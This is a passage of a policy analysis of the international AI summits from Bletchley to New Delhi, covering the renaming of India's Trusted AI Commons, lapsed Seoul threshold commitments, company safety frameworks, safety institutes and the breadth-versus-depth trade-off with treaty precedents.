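The DGA Group, a consultancy, reports that negotiators renamed the Indian working group's planned collection of testing tools from "AI Safety Commons" to "Trusted AI Commons". Official papers contain both names and narrow down the date of the change, so the claim doesn't rest on the consultancy's report alone.

- On 9 December 2025, the Indian government announced a conference in Chennai that would look at ways to establish an "AI Safety Commons for the Global South". The announcement is in the Press Information Bureau's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave* (2025).
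- On 15 January 2026, EU member states received a notice that the European Commission intended to start discussing a declaration for the summit, the Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026).
- On 10 February, the Council's secretariat circulated a "revised" draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). It already has the name "Trusted AI Commons", and neither "risk" nor "safety" occurs in it.
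- On 13 February, member states received the same text again, this time for the EU's endorsement, in the Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026).
- On 21 February, India published the final version. It corrects "complimentarily" to "complementarity" and tidies up a few other slips, but the substance is identical.

The new name therefore dates from the nine weeks between 9 December and 10 February. The same papers contain a second substitution. The Indian announcement refers to the working group on "Safe & Trusted AI", while the draft has a section on "Secure and Trusted AI".

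Michael Kratsios's speech against global governance cannot have weakened the text, because he gave it more than a week after the draft reached Brussels. The one-day delay in publication did not change the substance either. Arab News reported at the time that the Indian minister was still collecting signatures.

The change of name is certain, but it is unclear from the papers how much the text was softened, if at all. The word "revised" means that at least one earlier draft existed, but that draft may have mentioned severe risks or may have been just as mild.

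The working group dropped the word "safety" from the name, but this seems to have made little difference to the tools themselves. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, an Indian think tank's analysis, quotes the group's framework for the Trusted AI Commons and describes its contents. They are technical resources for AI safety, including benchmarks, auditing tools and methods for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

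Balaraman Ravindran, the IIT Madras computer scientist who chaired the group, discussed the negotiations on a Carnegie India podcast, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026). He said that he and his co-chairs from Brazil and Japan had discussed mechanisms and wording but never disagreed about what the group should produce. All three thought that regulation should not stifle the spread of AI. He also prefers "trust" as the broader term, because AI needs to be safe and people need to see that it is. The new name may therefore have suited the Indian side too, whoever first suggested it.

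The timetable offers some evidence on whether diplomats were too stretched to address severe risks. In Brussels, the text went to a working party on telecommunications, which does not normally include specialists in biological weapons. The revised draft came 26 days after the notice about starting discussions. The DGA Group reports that the EU withheld support from some of the summit's planned products because it thought they duplicated UN work. Officials with time to spot duplication probably also had time to ask for a sentence on severe risks, and they may have asked without success.

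### Bargained wording

That last possibility points to the main weakness of comparing declarations. A subject can be missing because nobody raised it, because the host left it out of the first draft, or because one government refused to sign a text that included it. The published wording is the same in all three cases, even though diplomats would have spent very different amounts of time on the subject. The political climate had also changed, as the G7 leaders' 2025 statement on AI had already shown.

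Who signed a declaration is also a poor guide to its wording. A year after complaining about the Paris text, Britain signed the New Delhi declaration, which mentioned "potential security aspects" but not national security. Something other than the wording must have mattered, perhaps a wish to be on good terms with India or to stand with the United States, which also signed this time.

The texts also don't measure the work that governments did. The safety institutes ran their largest joint test in July 2025, five months after governments signed a statement in Paris that does not mention testing. In New Delhi, governments welcomed the Trusted AI Commons, but Ravindran said in June 2026 that it had not received enough money to develop anything of its own. At first it will only collect tools that others have made, as it would have under its original name.

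People who were in New Delhi also disagree about how much participants discussed safety. Ravindran estimates that more than 60% of the events were about access, safety, cross-border collaboration and related matters. The podcast's written summary lists these topics as "safety, trust, and cross-border collaboration", leaving out "access", which makes the figure sound more impressive. Neither version gives a figure for severe risks. According to the DGA Group, participants discussed weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control a good deal at side events, but political and industry leaders hardly raised them in public.

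Ravindran thinks the organisers chose this emphasis deliberately, not through neglect. He thinks it would have been wrong to open a summit in the Global South by discussing a tiny chance of extinction when AI could do so much for basic health care and education there. If he is right, the organisers would presumably have made the same choice with twice as many diplomats.

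## What happened to the security work promised in 2023 and 2024

The third premise of the displacement argument is that frontier security work suffers when the summit agenda fills up. Work can continue without appearing in a declaration, so checking what came of each promise that governments and companies made at Bletchley and Seoul is a better test than reading the declarations. If a shortage of ministers' time harmed the work, the parts that needed ministers should have lapsed while those with their own staff and budget survived.

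### The thresholds ministers promised at Seoul

The clearest case is a promise that ministers from 27 countries and the EU made on 22 May 2024. They planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe, and to define the capabilities that could create such a risk. In the text on the website of Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, they stated "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

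A threshold is a level of danger that someone fixes in advance, together with what has to happen when a model reaches it. Many thresholds concern capability, such as whether a model can give someone with no laboratory training useful help with a pathogen. A threshold can also limit the risk itself, expressed as a probability and a severity. To take invented numbers, a government might refuse any model with more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a thousand deaths. Testers can check a capability fairly directly, but to check a limit on risk they also have to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model and how often the safeguards would stop them.

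Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe how a developer should combine the two:

1. The developer decides how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm.
2. It works out how a model could cause that harm, and picks a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a test of hacking ability.
3. For each level of danger, it sets a level of protection that must already work, such as the share of harmful requests that its filters block.
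4. If the model reaches the danger level and the protection falls short, the developer pauses development or release until it has fixed the problem.

At Seoul, ministers had already done part of the second step by naming two dangerous capabilities: helping with chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight. They also listed factors an assessment might consider, including how well safeguards resist attack and how widely people use the system, but they had not specified how much help with a weapon would be too much.

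Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release their models, and that governments would together set "thresholds where risks become severe". China joined the ministers' discussions but did not sign.

Neither the Paris Statement, issued less than nine months after Seoul, nor the New Delhi Declaration contains a threshold or a list of dangerous capabilities. Judging by these texts, governments did not carry their half of Donelan's plan beyond Seoul.

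The wording of the promise made this easy, because it left no one in particular responsible when the deadline passed. In the same statement, ministers gave their safety institutes specific jobs, such as sharing evaluation datasets and working together on guidelines for safety testing. For the thresholds, they named the private sector, civil society and academia as partners, but did not assign an institute, a lead government or a budget.

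The task was also hard. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies with published safety frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without a measurable definition. If the firms that build the models could not do this for their own products, 27 governments and the EU were unlikely to manage it in nine months. But the companies had produced rough capability thresholds, which governments could have used as a first draft. Technical difficulty can therefore explain why governments did not agree on a probability of disaster, but not why there was no proposal at all.

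Work on thresholds continued outside the summits, in company policies and in law. Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and fines them up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as one. California can therefore punish a company for crossing its thresholds, but the company sets those thresholds itself, whereas the ministers at Seoul had planned to set them jointly.

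### The companies' frameworks

Sixteen companies made their promise a day before the ministers did, and AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has the full text. The companies agreed to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable, and give specific examples of such situations. They would "not develop or deploy" a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They also agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit showing how they had done this.

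Four more companies joined later. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that officials added names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. *Frontier AI Safety Policies* (undated), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists what each company has published. The table combines METR's list with the list of original signatories.

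| | Original 16 signatories | Later four |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework for severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | none |
| Published nothing of the kind | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the same total and counts eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, as having broken the promise. Little had changed by July 2026. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and told Mistral to publish a full one. Mistral answered in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that its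 models are open, so the businesses that use them can build in whatever controls they need. That may be a reasonable way to sell software, but Mistral had promised to publish a framework of its own.

Mistral, France's best-known AI company, had no framework to show when France hosted the Paris summit, which was the deadline for publishing one. A session on whether companies had kept their commitments would have been awkward for France, no matter how many diplomats it had available.

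Twelve of the twenty companies published frameworks, which is still a better result than the governments achieved. The summits didn't prompt all of them, since Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, two months before Bletchley, according to METR's *Published company policies*. But the deadline probably led some of the others to publish sooner.

The twelve frameworks scored poorly when Stelling and colleagues assessed them against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic did best with 34%, Cohere worst with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal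 auditors.

These scores measure what companies wrote down, and a careful company might do more than it promises. Stelling and colleagues also concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Siméon Campos, one of those colleagues, co-wrote the RUSI commentary calling for follow-up on these frameworks, so he had a view on the matter before he helped score them.

Since then, some of the companies that had promised the most have withdrawn some of their promises. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Anthropic did so in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its policy, which replaced binding promises with recommendations for the whole industry that the company does not commit to follow alone. The institute is a campaigning organisation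 and chose the reviewers, several of whom are known for their concern about advanced AI, as Axios points out. But readers can check the change at Anthropic by comparing the old and new versions of its policy.

Whether this breaks the Seoul commitments is debatable. The signatories wrote that their approaches might evolve, provided they explained the changes in public. But their promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stayed too high had no exception for what competitors were doing. A company that will stop only if its rivals stop has added a condition to that promise, which goes beyond changing its approach.

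The four companies have large safety teams and retreated under pressure from one another, not because diplomats were overloaded. The retreat is still indirectly linked to the summits. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms that others could verify. The Future of Life Institute complains that nobody has said what would trigger such a pause, what would end it or who would judge. An agreed threshold for severe risk could have served as the trigger, and only governments could make it apply to everyone.

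The companies kept making voluntary promises. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that in September 2026, six of the Seoul signatories agreed with the White House to strengthen their internal controls and accept outside audits, again with no announced means of enforcement.

### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, governments also agreed to support a scientific report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. In Seoul, ministers welcomed the interim version and looked forward to the final one before the Paris summit.

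The promise to produce an International AI Safety Report has been kept better than any of the others. The first full edition, by 96 experts, came out on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the Paris summit. Two shorter updates followed that autumn, and the second edition appeared on 3 February 2026, in time for the New Delhi summit. Bengio presented it there himself, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). The second edition was published even though the United States withheld its support.

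The scientists also kept tracking subjects that governments had stopped writing about. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* covers the companies' frameworks and cites a study of how well firms had kept earlier voluntary promises. Firms did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a model. Protecting weights matters more for catastrophic risk, because a thief who has them can remove the model's safeguards.

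The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares the companies' thresholds and explains them as "if-then commitments", in which a company takes a certain step if a model reaches a certain capability. Amazon's thresholds cover weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and the automation of AI research. Under one framework, the company would halt further development if a model reached the highest tier of hacking ability. Officials had no public comparison of thresholds when the Seoul deadline passed, but by early 2026 they had one that they could have used to draft a common set.

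The report survived for fairly clear reasons. It has a chair and a team of writers, and Britain's technology department publishes it. Scientists write the text, so ministers don't have to settle its wording line by line, and a government that dislikes the result can withhold its endorsement. None of this guarantees that ministers will give the report the time and interest needed to act on it, and governments left severe risks out of the declaration that followed each edition.

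### The institutes and their network

At Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU announced a "shared ambition" to build an international network of AI safety institutes. They gave no date, but the network held its first meeting six months later.

More governments then founded their own institutes, while safety was losing its place at the summits. India announced one on 30 January 2025, and France created one the next day, less than two weeks before the Paris summit. Canada had committed 50 million Canadian dollars over five years to its institute. Australia announced one in November 2025, with almost 30 million Australian dollars over four years. These sums are not large, but they pay for staff whose jobs do not depend on the theme of the next summit.

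The institutes changed their names more than their work. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes when the international network of AI safety institutes did the same in December 2025. Britain's institute also took over as the network's coordinator. Brookings wrote in March 2026 that the American centre still convened the network, but that seems to be out of date.

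The Commerce Department renamed the American centre in June 2025 and gave it the additional task of guarding American companies against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. The department had already cancelled plans for the centre's staff to attend the Paris summit. In October 2026 the centre got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This change probably means little for its work. President Trump wants everyone to call AI "super intelligence", and *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a cabinet secretary correcting a reporter's wording during a nationwide halt to flights. The administration's plan to move three of the centre's officials to the White House matters more for the centre's capacity.

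The institutes depend on access to models. At Bletchley, several companies agreed to let Britain's institute test their models before release, but in April 2024 journalists found that many firms had not yet given it that access to their most advanced models. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that companies were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common procedures. His complaint supports the case for joint testing, which the network took up in its later exercises. Outside testing has since improved at some firms. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute praised outside testing at OpenAI, but found that companies' frameworks still sometimes lacked truly independent audits.

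The institutes survived, and there are now more of them, but their network's joint work has mostly been about how to measure what a model can do. The network could tell ministers, for example, that a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and how reliable that figure is. It has no authority to decide that 60% is too much, which was a matter for the threshold work.

### What companies promised in New Delhi

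At the fourth summit, the Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a new set of voluntary company promises. Indian firms and some of the leading global developers endorsed them. Fortune (2026) discussed them under the heading "A pair of safety commitments", which overstates how much they concern safety.

The first promise is to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use AI. India's technology ministry said the purpose was to provide evidence on "jobs, skills, productivity, and economic transformation", according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. The second is to improve how companies evaluate their systems in different languages, cultures and local settings.

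Neither promise concerns severe risks directly. Usage statistics might show an unusual number of questions about pathogens, but companies would be very unlikely to include that in a public summary meant for labour economists. Better testing in more languages is more relevant to security, since the institutes' joint tests found that agents can behave differently in Farsi than in English, and someone who wants help with a weapon can ask in any language. But a company could fully keep the promise by testing only whether its chatbot gives good farming advice in Marathi.

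In Seoul in 2024, companies accepted, at least on paper, that they might have to abandon a model, whereas in New Delhi they agreed only to publish some usage data and run more tests. The data are due by the next summit, according to *The Big Picture*, a note from the consultancy The Asia Group, so nobody can tell whether the companies have kept that promise until the summit meets in Geneva in June 2027. The 2024 commitments still apply to all their signatories, but they are voluntary.

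### Did staff and budgets make the difference?

At first sight, the record fits the idea that staffed work survived and work for ministers lapsed.

| Work | Own staff and money | Needed ministers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared thresholds | No | Yes | No thresholds in any later summit declaration |
| International AI Safety Report | Yes | Only to commission and welcome it | Two full editions and two updates |
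| Safety institutes and network | Yes | To found and fund them | More institutes, new names, a changed American mandate |
| Company frameworks | Yes | No | 12 of 20 published by METR's count |
| Companies' pledges to pause | Yes | No | Weakened or dropped at four leading companies |

A shortage of money or specialists does not explain the last row of the table. No other organisation in the table has more of either than the leading AI companies, yet they weakened the most important part of what they had promised. A shortage of staff does not explain the missing frameworks either, because a small team can write one in a few months, and IBM and Samsung could easily have paid for that.

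The American centre is another exception. It kept its staff but stayed away from Paris and took no part in the largest joint test, because the US government wanted something different from its staff there. The EU's rules and California's law are exceptions of the opposite kind, since they took a great deal of politicians' time and still went ahead. Politicians found the time because they wanted the result, and European officials also had a legal duty to deliver it.

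The effects of staffing and political will are hard to separate. A government that funds an institute has shown interest in the subject, so the institutes' survival could reflect interest as much as capacity. But a budget also protects work when interest fades. Britain's institute outlasted a change of government and a decline in enthusiasm for safety, perhaps because closing it would have required a decision. The work on thresholds could lapse without a decision because it had no budget.

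That leaves the thresholds as the work most likely to have been displaced, though the case is only moderate. Ministers had promised proposals rather than an agreement, and officials and institute staff could have drafted those with very little ministerial time. France also had plenty of people preparing its summit. But the French government wanted other themes, and no other signatory seems to have taken over the job. A draft finished in January 2025 would also have faced a hostile new American administration. Lack of will explains more of the failure than lack of time, though a named official with a small budget might have kept the work going until somebody wanted it again.

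Lack of will explains what happened to the companies' pledges much better than displacement by other summit topics does, and the pressure on the companies came from competitors. The safety report and the institutes mostly continued, so the only loss that displacement could explain is that leaders made little use of what the experts produced.

The premise also requires that security lost more than other subjects did, which is hard to judge because some promises were more specific than others. The Seoul ministers' statement set deadlines only for the thresholds and the scientific report. Under innovation and inclusivity, ministers promised to support small firms, workers' skills and AI education, but named no product that anyone could look for later. The failure on frontier security is visible partly because ministers made specific promises about it. Their promises on skills and education may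 have come to just as little with hardly anyone noticing.

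## How a broad agenda keeps more states involved

Defenders of a broad agenda start from the point that a shared threshold for dangerous models would restrain only the governments that accepted it. Most governments have no frontier developer to restrain, but some of them will matter anyway. A country with no AI companies can still host the data centre where a foreign firm trains its model, let smuggled chips through its ports, or take in a developer that dislikes the rules elsewhere. Defenders doubt that such countries would keep sending officials to meetings only about biological weapons and loss of control.

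### What governments without frontier developers want

Okolo and Raji describe how far many countries are from building advanced AI. Only 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access. In Africa the figure is 37%, compared with 67% worldwide. They also cite an estimate that training a prominent model will cost a billion dollars by 2027. A minister from one of these countries has more urgent things to ask for than limits on models that nobody there could afford to train.

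These governments also worry about different risks. The African Union's AI strategy of July 2024 has four categories of risk, according to Okolo and Raji: environmental damage such as electronic waste; failures of AI systems such as bias; wider problems such as unemployment; and threats to African values, including misinformation and the loss of native knowledge. Engineered pandemics and loss of human control do not appear in their summary. An AI-assisted pandemic would hit countries with weak health systems hard, so the omission may reflect a shortage of specialists more than a considered judgement that the risk is small. Either way, an African delegation at a summit on frontier risks alone would be discussing risks that others had chosen.

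The argument from legitimacy is about what happens after a summit. Velasco and colleagues use "legitimacy" to mean that governments broadly accept a forum as fair, representative and entitled to make decisions. A minister has to defend an international rule before a parliament and local companies, which is harder if rich countries wrote it among themselves. Okolo and Raji give a warning from data protection, where the EU's law became a model for much of the world. Critics objected that many of the countries copying it had different social norms and less capacity to enforce it, which can leave a government unable to apply a rule it adopted in good faith.

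But a summit can bring in the additional countries it needs for legitimacy without covering more subjects. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda attended the Bletchley summit, where the talks centred on frontier models. A host could invite a hundred governments to discuss testing and incident reports, and give each a say in the rules, without adding a session on jobs. Defenders of a broad agenda have to show that those governments would stay away from such a meeting, or come and refuse to agree to anything.

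### Trading one subject for another

Issue linkage is the standard reason to expect that extra subjects help. Suppose a government would lose 2 units of whatever it values by accepting inspections of its data centres, and would gain 3 from cheap access to computing power. It would refuse inspections if they were the only subject. If a richer government values the inspections at 4 and would lose 1 by supplying the computing power, a deal covering both subjects leaves the first government better off by 1 and the richer one by 3. The deal works only if the first government cannot get the computing power without accepting inspections.

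The best-known evidence comes from farm trade. Christina Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, studied American negotiations with Japan and the European Union over agriculture between 1970 and 1999. Japan and the EU both protected their farmers, who were well organised and had powerful allies in government. Davis found that they opened their farm markets more when a formal negotiating agenda tied agriculture to industrial goods. She argues that this linkage brought manufacturers into the lobbying, because those who stood to lose an export deal if the farm talks failed had a reason to press their governments for concessions on food. Japan had long resisted rice imports but accepted a minimum quantity at the end of the Uruguay Round, a set of global trade talks that covered many sectors.

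Davis's findings support the defenders of a broad agenda, but the trade negotiators had a package that governments expected to accept or reject as a whole. The hosts at New Delhi put many subjects on one programme without making any of them conditional on another. In the declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, governments recognised the Trusted AI Commons, whose tools "all can access and adapt to their contexts". A country can use those tools, and every other voluntary resource in the declaration, without doing anything about severe risks.

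Defenders can reply that conditions come later, once governments trust one another. Trade is again a fair comparison, since governments had negotiated for decades before the Uruguay Round. But the farm deals also depended on exporters who lobbied for them, and no comparable group yet has a reason to lobby for AI inspections. Cloud companies might become one if they could sell to more countries once those countries accepted inspections.

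Extra subjects can lose support too, as the passages on diversity and the environment did with Washington in Paris.

### Who signed at each summit

The signatory lists are a rough test of whether a broad agenda attracts governments. The table uses the lists from the UK Government, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the Prime Minister of Canada and the Indian ministry.

| Declaration | Date | Countries | Of which African | China | United States | Britain |
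|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 1 November 2023 | 28 | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, leaders | 21 May 2024 | 10 | 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, ministers | 22 May 2024 | 27 | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris | 11 February 2025 | 58 | 7 | Yes | No | No |
| New Delhi | 21 February 2026 | 86, later 90 | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The EU signed all five texts. The African Union Commission also signed in Paris, and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency, signed in New Delhi.

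Two of the lists grew after their summits. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit. The New Delhi total changed several times, which explains why published figures differ. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that the Indian government announced 88 endorsements on 21 February, from 86 countries and two organisations. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91 by 24 February. An undated list from the Embassy of India, Belgrade has 89 names, and the ministry's fuller list, which adds Colombia, has 92. Singh and colleagues give the total as 92 countries plus the EU and IFAD, which counts the two organisations twice.

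Signature counts are weak evidence that a broad agenda keeps more states involved, because the hosts of the broader summits also invited many more countries. The two summits with the broadest agendas collected by far the most signatures, and New Delhi had three times as many countries as Bletchley. But every participant that Britain invited to Bletchley signed, according to Velasco and colleagues, while in Paris participants came from more than 100 countries and 58 signed. No host has invited a hundred governments to a summit on frontier risk, so nobody knows how many would have come.

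Some of the original group also stopped signing when the agendas broadened. Six of the 28 Bletchley countries did not sign in Paris: Britain, the United States, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. In New Delhi, all of the 28 except Nigeria and Türkiye signed. Nigeria's absence counts against the view that development topics keep developing countries involved. South Africa also signed in Paris but not in New Delhi, where access for the Global South was the main theme. Africa's share of the countries that signed rose only from 11% at Bletchley to 13% at New Delhi, and most African governments have never signed any of the declarations.

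China's record also shows no clear link between how broad a text was and whether it signed. It signed the fairly narrow Bletchley text and the broad ones from Paris and New Delhi, but neither of the Seoul texts in between. According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, the organisers had invited China only to the ministers' meeting, so it had no chance to sign the leaders' declaration. The law firm Freshfields noted at the time that China did not sign the ministers' statement either. China may have disliked that text, which was more specific about weapons than any other, or resented being left out of the leaders' meeting the day before. But a state may also be missing for reasons other than objection. Ireland signed at Bletchley and was missing from both Seoul lists, and few people would conclude that it objected to AI safety.

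Britain and the United States did not sign the declaration at the Paris summit. A spokesperson for the British prime minister told Reuters that Britain would only join initiatives "in the UK's national interest". A year later both governments signed in New Delhi, where the agenda was at least as broad. The breadth of the agenda therefore cannot alone explain who signs. The wording, the host, the guest list and relations between governments at the time also mattered.

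Russia and Ukraine are both on the New Delhi list, as are Iran and Israel. Singh and colleagues treat this wide support as proof that a country from the Global South can set the terms of a major technology negotiation. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) is more critical and describes the week as big on investment but "thinner on binding commitments". Both descriptions fit, since governments at war with each other can sign the same text if signing doesn't change what either of them does.

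### Whether more members mean weaker commitments

Political scientists call this the breadth–depth trade-off. Depth is how much an agreement changes what a state does, compared with what it would have done without the agreement. If every member must accept the same obligation and the most reluctant member can refuse, each new reluctant member weakens the obligation.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, suggest that governments can avoid much of this loss through "sequential construction". The states that want the most cooperation first agree on demanding rules among themselves, then admit others as those states become willing to cooperate more. Newcomers must accept or refuse the existing agreement, so they cannot weaken its original terms. Downs and colleagues checked the idea against the history of the European Union and 20 environmental agreements.

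The AI summits grew in a different order. Britain kept the first meeting small but chose guests more for their importance and regional variety than for their enthusiasm about strict rules. Later hosts widened the series before anyone had agreed on a threshold. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, give a reason to think this is the worst time to grow. They argue that the trade-off between breadth and depth is present in the first agreement a group of states makes, because members of a large group want such different things. They expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. Governments at the AI summits have not yet made a first agreement with any binding obligation.

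Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, challenges the idea that admitting more states makes an agreement shallower. In his model of bargaining among self-interested states, this trade-off disappears for many kinds of cooperation once members may set their policies at different levels. For example, one state may be willing to cut a pollutant by half and another by only a tenth. If both must make the same cut, admitting the reluctant state reduces the agreed cut to a tenth. If each can make its own cut, the reluctant state cuts by a tenth and the other still cuts by half.

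Applied to AI, this suggests an agreement with different duties for different members. Countries with frontier developers could accept tests before release, while others could report incidents and check who is renting large amounts of computing power. Different duties would not suit every rule. If a country could join with a low standard and then invite developers to train models there, the strict members would lose their developers and much of the agreement's benefit. Summit declarations have so far used one text for everyone, which is when adding members reduces depth the most.

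The depth of a written agreement can also be a poor guide to how its members behave. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, distinguishes what members promise from how much membership changes their behaviour, which it estimates from the extra trade between members. Judged by changes in behaviour, Bletchley may have been deeper than its soft wording suggests, because several governments founded safety institutes around the same time. Nobody has yet made a similar estimate for the 90 countries that signed in New Delhi.

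### Two treaties that offered something in return

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in 1968, is the usual precedent for trading benefits for restraint. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the treaty recognises their right to civilian nuclear energy, and members agree to share equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses. The five recognised nuclear powers also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. About 190 states have joined, with different obligations for different members, as in Gilligan's model.

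It is hard to say how many states joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to get reactor technology. Some already had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, and others mainly wanted their neighbours to give up the bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. India has always objected that the treaty permanently allows some states to have nuclear weapons while forbidding them to the rest.

Sharing nuclear technology for peaceful purposes also made it easier to build weapons. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, particularly when they felt threatened. Governments that share AI would face a worse version of this problem. A cluster of chips that runs a health service could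 be switched to running a hacking agent within a day, and inspectors cannot recover a model's weights once they have left the country. Access through a remote service is safer because the provider can monitor it and cut it off.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, had more success by offering money. It initially gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but China and India stayed out because they did not want to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. At a meeting in London in 1990, the parties agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' additional costs of switching to other chemicals. Developing countries received half the seats on the committee that runs it. The fund began with $160 million for three years, plus another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and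 India in 1992, and every member of the United Nations eventually followed.

Money was only part of why countries joined the Montreal Protocol. The protocol restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, which made staying out expensive, and manufacturers were already developing substitutes. Governments that want similar leverage over AI would need something to withhold from non-members, perhaps advanced chips.

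Both sides of the summit dispute can cite the ozone case. Defenders of a broad agenda can point out that an agreement on a global danger had to offer poorer countries something. But the protocol had a narrow subject, and Velasco and colleagues credit its clear scope with part of its success. The fund paid for what the agreement required, and delegations did not have to discuss unrelated subjects. A close AI equivalent would be a fund for testing laboratories, incident reporting and secure data centres in countries that cannot afford them. It would reward governments for joining without adding subjects to the agenda.

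### Sharing AI's benefits as an incentive

Researchers have begun to work out what such an offer might contain. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a GovAI report by Claire Dennis and colleagues (2025), distinguishes between sharing the resources needed to build AI, access to finished systems, and the money AI earns. It treats support for international governance as one of several motives for sharing, alongside development and countries' wish to control their own technology. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) links benefit sharing to governance more explicitly. Under the plan, member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stop non-members from undercutting the arrangement.

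The three kinds of sharing differ as bargaining tools. Access to a finished system costs little to provide and is easy to withdraw, but a government can already buy it, or download an open model for free. At New Delhi, the American delegation offered to sell technology to any country that wanted it. Promising access in exchange for inspections is therefore unlikely to persuade many governments unless the systems are clearly better than what they can get elsewhere. Computing power is scarcer and gives the provider more leverage, but it also carries more risk of misuse. A share of future profits might be worth the most, but a poor country would have to trust a promise that companies or legislators could abandon ten years later.

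The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, one of the voluntary frameworks from New Delhi, is the closest the summits have come to benefit-sharing. It promotes access to basic AI resources and local innovation. According to Singh and colleagues, 25 countries and international organisations endorsed it, compared with 92 for the declaration that mentions it. The others may have needed more time, or governments that might have to provide the resources may have preferred to "take note" of the charter. It also attaches no safety condition to access, so even with many more signatures it would not have traded access for safety commitments.

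### When more members are worth weaker terms

A simple formula helps to compare a small strict agreement with a large loose one. Suppose that its value is

value = C × D

where *C* is the share of the risk inside the member countries, from 0 to 1, and *D* is the depth of what they agreed. A change from *C*₀ and *D*₀ to *C*₁ and *D*₁ is worth making only if *C*₁*D*₁ is greater than *C*₀*D*₀. The largest loss of depth that extra coverage can justify is therefore

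1 − *C*₀/*C*₁

For small changes, this means coverage has to rise by a greater percentage than depth falls. For large changes, the percentages differ. Doubling coverage, a 100% rise, justifies losing only half the depth.

| Coverage before (invented) | Coverage after (invented) | Largest loss of depth worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 8% |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 26% |
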